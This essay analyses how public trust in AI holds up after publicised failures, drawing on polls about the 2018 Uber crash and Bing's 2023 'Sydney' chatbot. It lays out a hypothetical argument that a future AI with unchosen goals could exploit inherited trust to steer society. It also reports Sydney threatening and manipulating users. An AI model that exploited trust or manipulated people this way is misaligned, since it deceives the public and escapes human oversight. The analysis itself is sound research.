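# The fragility of public trust in AI after high-profile failures

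## What it means to trust an AI system, and why it matters whether that trust lasts

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an AI system, or the company behind it, when the outcome is uncertain. A patient takes this kind of risk by following a chatbot's advice about a medicine, as does a firm that gives an AI agent (a program that carries out computer tasks by itself) access to its files. Engineers were already writing about trust in automation in the 1970s, and the subject reached a wider public when chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT came into everyday use.

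The best-known public failures of AI products include the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, the historically inaccurate pictures of people that Google's Gemini produced in 2024, an update in 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Each was an exposed failure, meaning that the public learned of it and could attribute it to a system or company. After such a failure, trust may fall and stay low, fall and recover, or hardly change, or distrust may spread to other systems. The outcome matters to an argument about more capable systems that may come later.

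### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for describing trust in AI systems comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), in which the industrial engineers Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and process plants. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

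The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had earlier defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions, combines them in a simple model in which a person's willingness results from weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Willingness is the more useful sense for public failures, because news of an accident can raise the risk someone sees in using a system without changing their opinion of its general quality. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, also call this sense the most common one for AI. They credit it to Lee and See, though the wording is closer to Mayer's.

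Pollsters measure stated trust, which can differ from how much the same person relies on AI. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations from human experts and from AI. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Students believed teaching assistants had real expertise but avoided asking them, for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. Pal and colleagues conclude that judgments of competence drive trust, while ease of access and privacy drive reliance.

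Eight students are too few to show how common this is, and they reported their own reliance. But national polls show a similar gap. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* covers a 2026 Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 US adults, in which 51% used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was virtually unchanged at 21%. Worry also seems to deter few people. According to YouGov figures in Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It*, 55% of Americans with at least one concern about AI use it weekly, compared with 61% of those with none.

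To judge whether people trust AI too much or too little, one has to compare their trust with how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust calibrated when the two match. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, in their usage, is trust that falls short of what the system can do, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

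Two features of calibration, resolution and specificity, matter after a failure. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability; when it is poor, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A person with high functional specificity may trust a chatbot to draft a letter but not to do arithmetic, and a person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the system's capability changes from one moment to the next. A fall in trust can be an improvement if trust was too high before, but it can also go too far. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information from chatbots, cites earlier work in which lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about when to use it.

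### Skill, honesty, and the object of trust

Competence trust is the belief that a system can do the task well, which a chatbot loses when it gets a sum wrong. Integrity trust is the belief that a system or its maker is honest and acts on acceptable principles. A company loses this kind of trust by concealing a known defect. Many researchers add benevolence, the belief that the other party means well by the user. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, used all three to sort what ten applicants for US food assistance told them about a chatbot for benefits questions. For public failures, benevolence can usually be grouped with integrity because the same news story tends to raise doubts about both a company's motives and its honesty.

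Integrity is awkward to ascribe to software, as Haritz and colleagues acknowledge. Lee and See observed that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They also noted that people attribute motives to machines more readily as the machines take on human traits such as speech, as chatbots have. A user's trust in an assistant's integrity may therefore be partly a judgment of the company and partly a judgment of the assistant's apparent character.

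The two kinds of trust may also affect behaviour differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after a conversation with an AI, and 38 to 44% of them, depending on the condition, switched from approval to rejection. Of the dimensions of trust measured, only competence trust had a significant positive effect on reliance. The effect was modest (standardised coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040), and a single result so close to the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence. If the finding holds more widely, though, a scandal about a company's honesty could lower stated trust considerably while barely changing how much people use its AI.

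In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. Their own data, from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, are about the broader question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Someone who answers "bad" can still use a chatbot.

Trust also differs between products. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), an average of 29% of respondents said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% said they trusted Gemini. Trust in a product can even rise while trust in its industry falls. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) dates the peak of US trust in the AI industry to October 2025 and finds that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the year, yet Gemini gained six points. In research on trust between people, Lee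 and See had likewise found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific partner.

### The argument about a successor system

These distinctions matter for a line of reasoning about the longer term, which runs as follows.

1. Today's AI assistants gather trust. People act on their advice, hand them tasks and check less of what they produce.
2. A successor system, meaning a later and more capable AI that takes over the brand, interface or users of today's assistants, inherits that trust.
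3. The successor system has goals of its own, which neither its maker nor its users chose.
4. A system with such goals can use people's trust to shape society, for example through the advice they follow and the decisions they leave to it.

If all four premises hold, a system that does not exist yet could influence people through the trust they now place in AI assistants. Premise 3 is a supposition. The argument is about what would follow if such a system came about, and does not require that to be likely.

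The objection is that trust falls quickly when failures are exposed. If a chatbot misbehaves and the news spreads, people think less of it within days. A successor system would then inherit goodwill that any scandal could wipe out without warning, including one about its own conduct, which would make that goodwill an unreliable way to influence anything over years.

Put in a word, the objection holds that public trust is fragile. But "fragile" blurs three possibilities. Suppose that people expect an assistant to get 95 answers in 100 right, and that a public failure reveals the true figure to be 90. Trust that tracks the evidence drops to 90 and stays there until the assistant changes. Trust that overreacts drops to, say, 60, and people stop using the assistant for tasks it does well. Trust that falls but soon returns may drop just as far, and a month later people again expect 95, although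 nobody has repaired anything. (If the company has repaired the fault, a return to 95 is simply more tracking, so a recovery by itself does not prove that people forgot.)

The meaning of the objection depends on how people's trust responds to failure. If people overreact, any successor system could lose its standing over a small fault, whatever its goals. If their trust follows the evidence, a successor would lose standing only to the extent that they learned of something that justified the loss. If their trust soon returns, a failure interrupts the channel for a while.

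Lee and See offer one reason to expect a mixture of these patterns. Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds and volatile when it rests on only one. It is also less fragile when it comes from understanding an agent's motives than when it comes only from the agent's record of reliability. Most of the evidence for this concerns relations between people, so for chatbots it is little more than a hypothesis.

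### Measuring a fall

Several measures help to tell the patterns apart. The size of the fall is the difference between answers to the same question before and after the failure. Its speed is the time from the news to the drop, but the spacing of the polls limits how precisely this can be measured. A yearly survey can't distinguish an overnight collapse from a slide over ten months. Duration is the time until trust regains its earlier level. If trust is still down at the last reading, only a minimum duration is known.

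Breadth is how far the damage to trust spreads, from one feature to the whole product, its maker, rival products and AI in general. Spillover is a change in trust in one system caused by the conduct of another. An industry-wide average is a poor guide to breadth. Gemini, for example, gained in a year that was bad for other brands.

The fifth measure, change in use, is the only one that concerns reliance, but it is an ambiguous sign of trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, points out that such records show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs. People may also follow advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, or because they already agreed with the advice, a problem that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises for laboratory measures. People whose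 use stays steady after a scandal may still trust the system, or they may distrust it but have no convenient alternative.

The most common mistake with the first four measures is to infer a fall in trust from a single poll. If a survey taken a week after a failure finds that 40% of people trust a product, the earlier figure may have been 60%, 40% or 30%. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders in November 2026, a lower share than for the other groups it asked about. This result compares tech leaders with other groups at one moment. It can't show whether confidence fell over a year of AI break-ins, because it doesn't include what Americans thought of tech leaders in January.

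Earlier readings can change how a poll result is interpreted. Search Engine Journal reports a Pew series on a related question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and the next three readings were 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Without the earlier readings, the 2026 figure might be mistaken for a reaction to that year's news. Coverage of a Quinnipiac poll in The Decoder is a milder example of the same problem. The headline says Americans trust AI less, but the article describes the trust figures as virtually unchanged.

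Detecting a change in trust takes at least two surveys, and even then the result can be wrong. Quinnipiac gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for its survey. If the earlier wave was of similar size, the margin on the difference is between four and five points, so a real fall of three points could easily go undetected. A drop larger than the margin may also have another cause, such as layoffs or an election between the two surveys. The most convincing design is to ask the same question before and after the failure, about both the product that failed and one that had no part in it. This comparison works only if distrust has not spread to the second product.

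## The 2018 Uber crash and trust in driverless cars

When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, researchers were already surveying Americans about their views of automated vehicles, so they could compare answers from just before the crash with answers from just after it. That comparison is why this study of trust in AI assistants starts with driverless cars, even though they don't give advice or hold conversations.

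On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. A backup driver was in the driver's seat. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Uber halted its tests in four cities, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

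The official account of the cause gave people reason to doubt both the car and the company. According to a summary by BTW Media, the backup driver was looking at her phone instead of the road, and Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber's record also gave people reason to doubt its integrity. After the crash, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) recalled that in 2016 Uber had refused to comply with California's law on automated vehicles, lost its registrations there and moved the cars to Arizona.

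### The first six weeks

In *Automated Vehicle Failure*, Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022) analysed a survey of 1,409 US adults that ran from about two weeks before the crash until April 30, six weeks after it. They focused on how vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, see automated vehicles, and examined general impression of the vehicles, trust, acceptance and perceived safety. They used the date of each response, along with age, gender, education, place of residence and main means of transport, to explain differences in the answers.

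General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all fell significantly after the crash. The first three returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but perceived safety was still down when the survey closed.

The recovery of trust can't have been a response to safer cars, because nobody had made them safer in that month. Uber's vehicles were off the road and the federal investigation was still open. Either people stopped thinking about the crash, or they had overreacted at first and then corrected themselves. The survey doesn't show which. It also compared people who answered on different dates, and its 1,409 answers were spread over eight weeks, so it could have missed a modest drop in trust that remained.

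Opinion polls better show the size of the initial fall in trust. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares a January poll of 2,201 adults with one of 2,202 adults that began 11 days after the crash. The share who considered self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, while the share who considered them safer fell from 33% to 27%, a net swing of 20 points. Because the "safer" group shrank by only six points, more than half of the 14-point rise in "less safe" must have come, on balance, from people who had previously given neither answer. The crash may have led many respondents with no firm view to decide that self-driving cars were less safe.

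There was a second crash in the same period. On March 23 a Tesla hit a highway median in California and killed its driver, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. Sixty percent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard at least some news about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla crash, so the 20-point swing belongs to both. An advocate of self-driving cars told the pollster that the public often lumps such vehicles together, although Uber was testing an experimental car and Tesla was selling a driver's aid. (Whether one AI system's failure lowers trust in others is a question that experiments can address more directly.)

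The reaction on Twitter seems to have been even larger. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) used software to score the sentiment of over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. The negative share of tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46%. The rise was smaller for tweets that mentioned Uber, from 19% to 30%, perhaps because many were about ordinary taxi rides.

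These figures are weak evidence about trust. A tweet that merely reports a death is likely to score as negative, whatever its writer thinks of driverless cars, and people who tweet after an accident are not a representative sample of the public. The study does show that the tone of discussion changed within about two weeks.

### AAA's yearly survey

The longest survey series comes from AAA, a federation of US motoring clubs, which has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that three in four were afraid in the first survey. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share was 78% in early 2017, 63% in December 2017 and 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash.

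Fear rose by 10 points overall but by 15 points among Millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). Millennials had been the quickest to accept the technology, so the most favourable opinions may also have been the least secure. However, the poll covered only about 1,000 people, so its sample of Millennials was small.

The 10-point rise in AAA's polls may overstate the effect of the crash, because it is measured from a low reading in December 2017. Fear had dropped by 15 points in less than a year, for no reason that is obvious from AAA's figures. If the December poll happened to reach an unusually confident sample, part of the rise after Tempe was a return to normal. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though, because Morning Consult found a change in the same direction with different questions and a different sample.

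In January 2019, ten months after the crash, AAA (2019) found that 71% of drivers were afraid of driverless cars, compared with 73% the previous April. At most two points of the ten-point rise had reversed, and that difference is within the survey's four-point margin of error.

AAA's results may still be compatible with the recovery within a month that Tapiro and colleagues observed. AAA asks about fear, which is closer to perceived safety than to general trust, and perceived safety was the one outcome that had not recovered in the earlier study. People may have gone back to approving of driverless cars in general while remaining more afraid of riding in one. If so, how long trust stayed down after the crash depends on which of these attitudes is measured.

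The comparable AAA surveys end in January 2019. AAA moved to a mostly online panel the following year, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. A later AAA release dates the break in comparability to 2021 instead. Summaries of the answers also vary. AAA described drivers as "too afraid" to ride in 2018 and as "afraid" in 2019, and one trade magazine later called them "nervous".

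The change matters because only 55% of drivers were afraid in 2022, which at face value is well below the level before the Uber crash. However, far more people are unsure in the newer surveys (28% in 2020, compared with 7% in April 2018). One rough correction is to count only drivers who said they were afraid or would trust the car. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the trusting share for 2022 and 2024, and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) gives the fearful share for 2025.

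| Survey | Afraid | Would trust | Afraid, among those who gave either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 78% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 79% |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 82% |

By this calculation, fear in 2022 was about as high as it had been just after the Tempe crash. The calculation can't fully correct for the break in the series, since people may use "unsure" differently online than on the telephone. But it removes the main reason to think the 2018 rise in fear had disappeared by 2022. The series shows only that the rise lasted until at least January 2019, and it can't establish when the rise ended.

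### A second rise, Cruise and the robotaxis

Fear of self-driving cars rose more in the newer surveys than it did after the Tempe crash. Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise*, written for one of AAA's clubs, reported that the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023. AAA had not expected the increase. Its director of automotive research pointed to well-known crashes in which drivers relied too much on the assistance systems already on sale, but no single accident stands out as the cause.

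In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that 66% of drivers in AAA's next survey, taken three months later, were afraid of self-driving cars, two points lower than before the accident. Fear may have been so high already that one more accident made little difference. Or it may have risen in October and fallen back by January, which a yearly survey would miss.

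By January 2025 the share had dropped to 61%. In two years, fear had fallen by seven of the 13 points it gained in the second rise, and it was still above its 2022 level. General trust recovered faster after Tempe, taking a month.

*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a paper on rare driving situations, cites press reports that Uber gave up on self-driving in 2020 and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. This doesn't prove that either company stopped because of lost trust. Other firms have expanded, and Waymo and Zoox now carry passengers without a driver in over a dozen cities between them, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

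The spread of robotaxis allows a first look at whether the public will rely on driverless cars, and so far few people have ridden in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Batur and Pendyala (2026), who surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time, put the share at roughly one in fourteen. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports a much higher figure, 18%, from a study by the car-services company Cox Automotive. The two larger surveys roughly agree, so the 18% is probably too high.

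In a Pew Research Center survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of this gap must exist because people who are already comfortable with the technology are more likely to try it. But in the Cox study, 83% of riders said their view of the technology had improved after the ride, which suggests that the experience also explains part of the gap.

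Nationally, the experience of a few riders has not outweighed the doubts of everyone else. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a separate survey whose questions have not changed since 2019. Over the period, comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined, while trust increased in Level 2 systems, which steer and brake but leave a person in charge. In Lee and See's terms, this is trust with some functional specificity, since drivers became more favourable to the kind of automation they could supervise and did not turn against automation in general.

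### Why the 2016 Tesla crash had less effect

Two years before the Tempe crash, a driver died in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged, and public opinion hardly moved. The crash happened on May 7, 2016, and became news on June 30. Lienert reported in *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* that the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July and found interest in self-driving cars about three points lower than six weeks earlier. Awareness of the technology had risen by about ten points. Boston Consulting Group surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China that July and found no significant change from the year before.

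These surveys asked about interest and willingness rather than fear, so the contrast with 2018 could be due to the different questions. AAA's surveys, which asked about fear, span both crashes. The share of drivers who were afraid went from about 75% in early 2016 to 78% in early 2017, a difference within the margin of error. The 2017 survey came months after the Tesla news, so it could have missed a short-lived rise, but the fear that followed the Tempe crash was still there ten months later.

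Within days of Herzberg's death, Stanford CIS offered the explanation that few people use Autopilot, but almost everyone is a pedestrian. Unlike a Tesla driver, who has chosen to buy the car and switch on the system, someone crossing a road has made no such choice and can't opt out. In AAA's April 2018 survey, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. Among the people Tapiro and colleagues surveyed, perceived safety was the measure that did not recover.

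Bystanders also respond differently from customers. They have no product to stop using, so their main recourse is political. *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, a study of pedestrians and cyclists, notes that feeling less safe can lead people to oppose laws that would put more automated vehicles on the road. A publicized failure could therefore lead to restrictions on a technology even if its users stayed loyal.

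I find this explanation plausible, but two crashes can't establish it, especially since they differed in other ways. The Tesla crash became news almost eight weeks after it happened, whereas the Tempe crash was public at once and a second death followed within five days. Tesla also told its drivers to supervise the system, while Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself, so the death in Tempe counted more directly against driverless travel.

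### Fear of injury and trust in advice

Figures from driverless cars should not be applied directly to chatbots. A person who fears a collision is thinking about sudden physical harm from a machine they can't control. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot can check it, ignore it or ask a friend. They may also never find out that the advice was bad, because a misleading answer about a medicine or a mortgage is much harder to recognise as a failure than a crash is.

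In 2018 hardly anyone outside the industry had ridden in a driverless car, so most respondents based their opinions almost entirely on news reports. Lee and See expected trust that rests on a single basis to be volatile. Regular users of an AI assistant can weigh a headline against the good and bad answers they have received, so their trust may be steadier than the polls after Tempe would suggest.

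The 2018 surveys could not measure reliance on driverless cars, because the public had no driverless service to stop using. Chatbot users, by contrast, can quit the day a failure becomes news, or complain and keep using the chatbot.

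## Bing's chatbot "Sydney", February 2023

In February 2023, people testing a new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, published conversations in which it had insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. The episode became known as "Sydney", after the code name Microsoft used during development. The evidence about trust comes from single polls, a few questions that pollsters asked both before and after the episode, and figures on how many people used Bing. No survey happened to be under way at the time, as one was during the Tempe crash.

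### From launch to phones in two weeks

Microsoft presented the chatbot on February 7 and gave access to people from a waiting list. It combined technology from OpenAI with Bing's search results. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, wrote that week that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

On February 14, Roose talked with the chatbot for two hours, a conversation he recounts in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the side of a personality that people hide, and it replied that it wanted to be free and alive. About an hour in, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and argued that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it listed sensible things to consider, then returned to the subject of love. Roose concluded that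 the chatbot was "not ready for human contact".

*Is Bing too belligerent?* describes a more hostile conversation between the chatbot and O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter. When he asked about its past mistakes, it denied them, compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

Microsoft offered an explanation on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Long sessions can't have been the whole cause, because O'Brien had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told him it was disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone, since the chatbot could defame people or suggest that users harm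 others.

Two days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began to decline to answer questions about how it worked.

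On February 22, less than a week after the cap, Microsoft brought the chatbot to its phone apps. More than a million people had tried it by then, according to Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023). In an interview carried in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, described the disturbing conversations as "literally a handful" among that many testers.

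Many testers disliked the cap more than the behaviour that had led to it. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash on social media. Microsoft acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back, and raised the limit to six turns the next week. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023), the limit was 20 by the end of March, above the 15 questions that Microsoft had blamed for the trouble. The company had been working on the model, so it may have fixed the fault, or it may have decided to accept more risk. In May, Microsoft (2023) dropped the waiting list.

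### Polls taken during and after the episode

Morning Consult surveyed 2,205 US adults from February 17 to 19, starting the day after Roose's column appeared. Its write-up, *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias*, reports that 63% had at least some concern about the accuracy of search engines that use AI. *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*, a longer Morning Consult memo with matching figures, adds that nearly one in three trusted AI search to provide factual results and one in four trusted it to avoid misinformation.

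Morning Consult gives no earlier results for any of these questions, so the figures show that trust in AI search was low in mid-February but can't show that anyone had lost trust because of Sydney.

Other answers in the survey suggest that much of the worry had different sources. Both Bing's chatbot and Google's rival, Bard, had given wrong answers in their launch demonstrations, which was a more obvious reason to doubt their accuracy than Sydney's declaration of love. The questions closest to the Sydney conversations were whether AI might encourage harmful behaviour, which worried 63%, and whether it might learn to function independently of humans, which worried nearly two in three. More people, three in four, worried about personal data privacy, which had no part in the episode. This comparison gives no sign of an effect from Sydney, but it can't rule one out, because people may always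 worry more about privacy than about strange chatbots.

Many respondents had probably never heard of the episode, since only half of adults had seen, read or heard at least something about AI chatbots. A month later, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, which had far more users than Bing's chatbot.

Two other surveys from that period, like Morning Consult's, measured trust only once. MediaPost's *In Generative AI We Trust?* covers a survey of 28,376 members of the research firm DISQO's panel, taken from February 28 to March 2. Nearly 60% trusted AI-generated content less than content made by people.

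In earlier waves of a regular tracking survey, Ipsos had asked Americans how much they trusted various sources of information. *Adding AI to ads, search and social media drastically lowers Americans’ trust* reports a new version of the question, in which respondents were to suppose that those sources used AI more widely. The drop in the headline is the difference between answers to the two versions, so it measures how people felt about the idea of more AI at that time, not a change since January.

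Some surveys did ask the same questions before and after the episode. In Pew's series on AI in daily life, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, but that question measures concern, not trust. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and the Harris Poll asked several questions closer to trust. They surveyed 2,050 adults in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out (MITRE, 2023), and 2,063 in July 2023 (MITRE, *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools*, 2023).

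| Share of US adults | November 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Believe today's AI is safe and secure | 48% | 39% |
| Believe AI is ready for critical defence uses | 54% | 46% |
| Comfortable with driverless ride services: Gen Z | 52% | 51% |
| Comfortable with driverless ride services: millennials | 53% | 51% |
| Comfortable with driverless ride services: Gen X | 33% | 32% |
| Comfortable with driverless ride services: boomers | 17% | 20% |

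With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points, so the nine-point fall in the first row is probably real. But it is a poor measure of Sydney's effect because, between the two waves, ChatGPT came into wide use, Google announced Bard and OpenAI released GPT-4. MITRE pointed to worries about jobs and deepfakes, and its *AI Trends* also mentions chatbots that spread disinformation or gave dangerous medical advice, but does not name Bing. At most, the two waves show that belief in the safety of AI fell during a period that included Sydney and that, if Sydney contributed, this belief had not fully recovered five months later.

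The rows on driverless ride services show that comfort with them hardly changed in any generation, while belief in the safety of AI as a whole fell by nine points. Americans grew more doubtful about AI in those months without becoming noticeably more afraid of a use that had little to do with chatbots. This fits what Lee and See called functional specificity, though the sample for each generation was small enough to hide a change of a few points.

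### How many people used Bing

On March 8, three weeks after Roose's column, Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. About a third of the new version's testers had not used Bing before. Testers had held more than 45 million chats, and daily use of the Bing phone app was six times its level before the launch.

The hundred million figure covers everyone who used Bing for any search, and most of them had no access to the chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many people trusted the chatbot. Mehdi credited the preview with only "a little bit of a boost" and gave more weight to the growth of Microsoft's Edge browser and to better ranking of ordinary search results. A rough calculation supports him. If the preview had three million users and a third of them were new to Bing, the newcomers would make up at most 1% of Bing's daily users.

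There is also no earlier figure to compare it with. TechYes' *Microsoft bing 100 million daily active users milestone* notes that Microsoft had not published a daily count before the chatbot's launch. The announcement shows that Bing had not lost a large part of its audience, but not whether that audience had grown by 2% or by 20%.

Outside measurements suggest Bing grew very little. IBTimes UK's *Bing market share stagnant since its debut, new statistics show* cites the web-analytics firm StatCounter, which put Bing's share of the world search market at 3.03% in January 2023 and 2.99% by the summer. Another firm, YipitData, counted 95.7 million visitors in February, 101.7 million in March, 96.4 million in April and 99.2 million in May, excluding mobile devices and China. Microsoft objected that such counts miss people who open the chatbot directly, and the analytics firm Similarweb agreed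 that it might be missing some chats in the Edge sidebar.

Bing's market share may have stayed flat because the Sydney episode made no difference to people's choice of search engine, or because it put off people who would otherwise have switched to Bing. In the Morning Consult memo, about three in ten adults were willing to change search engines for one with AI, and evidently very few of them did. But the chatbot worked only in Edge at first, most people had to wait for access, and respondents ranked AI last among the features that mattered to them in a search engine. These obstacles could explain the flat share even if the Sydney episode had no effect.

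The most useful figure would be the number of chats per tester in the week before February 16 and the week after. Microsoft published only the total up to early March, and its cap on conversation length would have distorted the comparison anyway.

Meanwhile, use of ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, kept growing. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 8% of employed Americans had used it for work in March 2023, about 12% in July 2023 and 20% in February 2024. MITRE conducted its second survey that same July. Stated confidence in the safety of AI was therefore falling while reliance on an AI product was rising.

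### Curiosity about a strange chatbot

Interest in Bing's chatbot may have risen because of its behaviour. On February 21, *Microsoft hits the publicity jackpot with unhinged Bing* (Bicheno, 2023) argued that the bad conversations had brought Microsoft valuable attention. Two weeks later, *Bing Chat one month in* (OnMSFT, 2023) reported that the waiting list had reached several million.

Even before the cap, Microsoft had noticed that some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully expected. Looking up a train time doesn't take more than five turns, so at least some of the people who complained about the cap must have wanted the long, wandering conversations in which the odd behaviour was most likely.

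Someone who asks a chatbot about its secret wishes takes almost no risk, because they aren't acting on the answer and may even hope for a bad one. If trust is willingness to be vulnerable, many of these conversations required hardly any, so their number is a poor measure of how much people trusted Bing. But curiosity can't explain all of the use. Testers gave 71% of the AI-generated search answers a thumbs-up in the first week, so many of them also found Bing useful for ordinary searches.

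If curiosity had been the main attraction, visits should have jumped and then faded. YipitData's count rose 6% in March and fell 5% in April, which fits that pattern, but it rose 3% in May. Because the count covers all of Bing, changes of this size could have many causes. Curiosity probably explains a good part of the sign-ups and long chats, but it isn't needed to explain the 100 million daily users.

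### A quick recovery, or little trust to lose

Public trust may have adjusted quickly, falling when the transcripts appeared and returning once Microsoft had shortened the conversations. Roose's trust clearly fell. He had preferred Bing to Google, but within about a week he was losing sleep over it, even though its advice about rakes was fine. He wrote that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem with such models, and that he worried they would learn to persuade people to do harm. He had lost less trust in the chatbot's competence than in its apparent character. But he is one columnist, and no poll recorded either a fall or a recovery in public trust.

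More likely, most people had little trust in AI search to begin with, and the quick fix ended the story before it could affect many of them. Half the country had heard nothing about AI chatbots, and only about a million people worldwide had tried this one. The cap came a day after Roose's column. Nobody could repeat his two-hour session after that, so reporters had less to write about.

The polls don't rule out a loss of trust, however. If 45% of Americans had trusted AI search to be factual in early February, and the share had dropped to a third by the time of Morning Consult's poll, nearly all of that loss would have had to come from the half of the public who had heard of AI chatbots. About one in four of them would have had to change their minds within days. That is possible, but it would be a very large reaction to a product that few of them could use.

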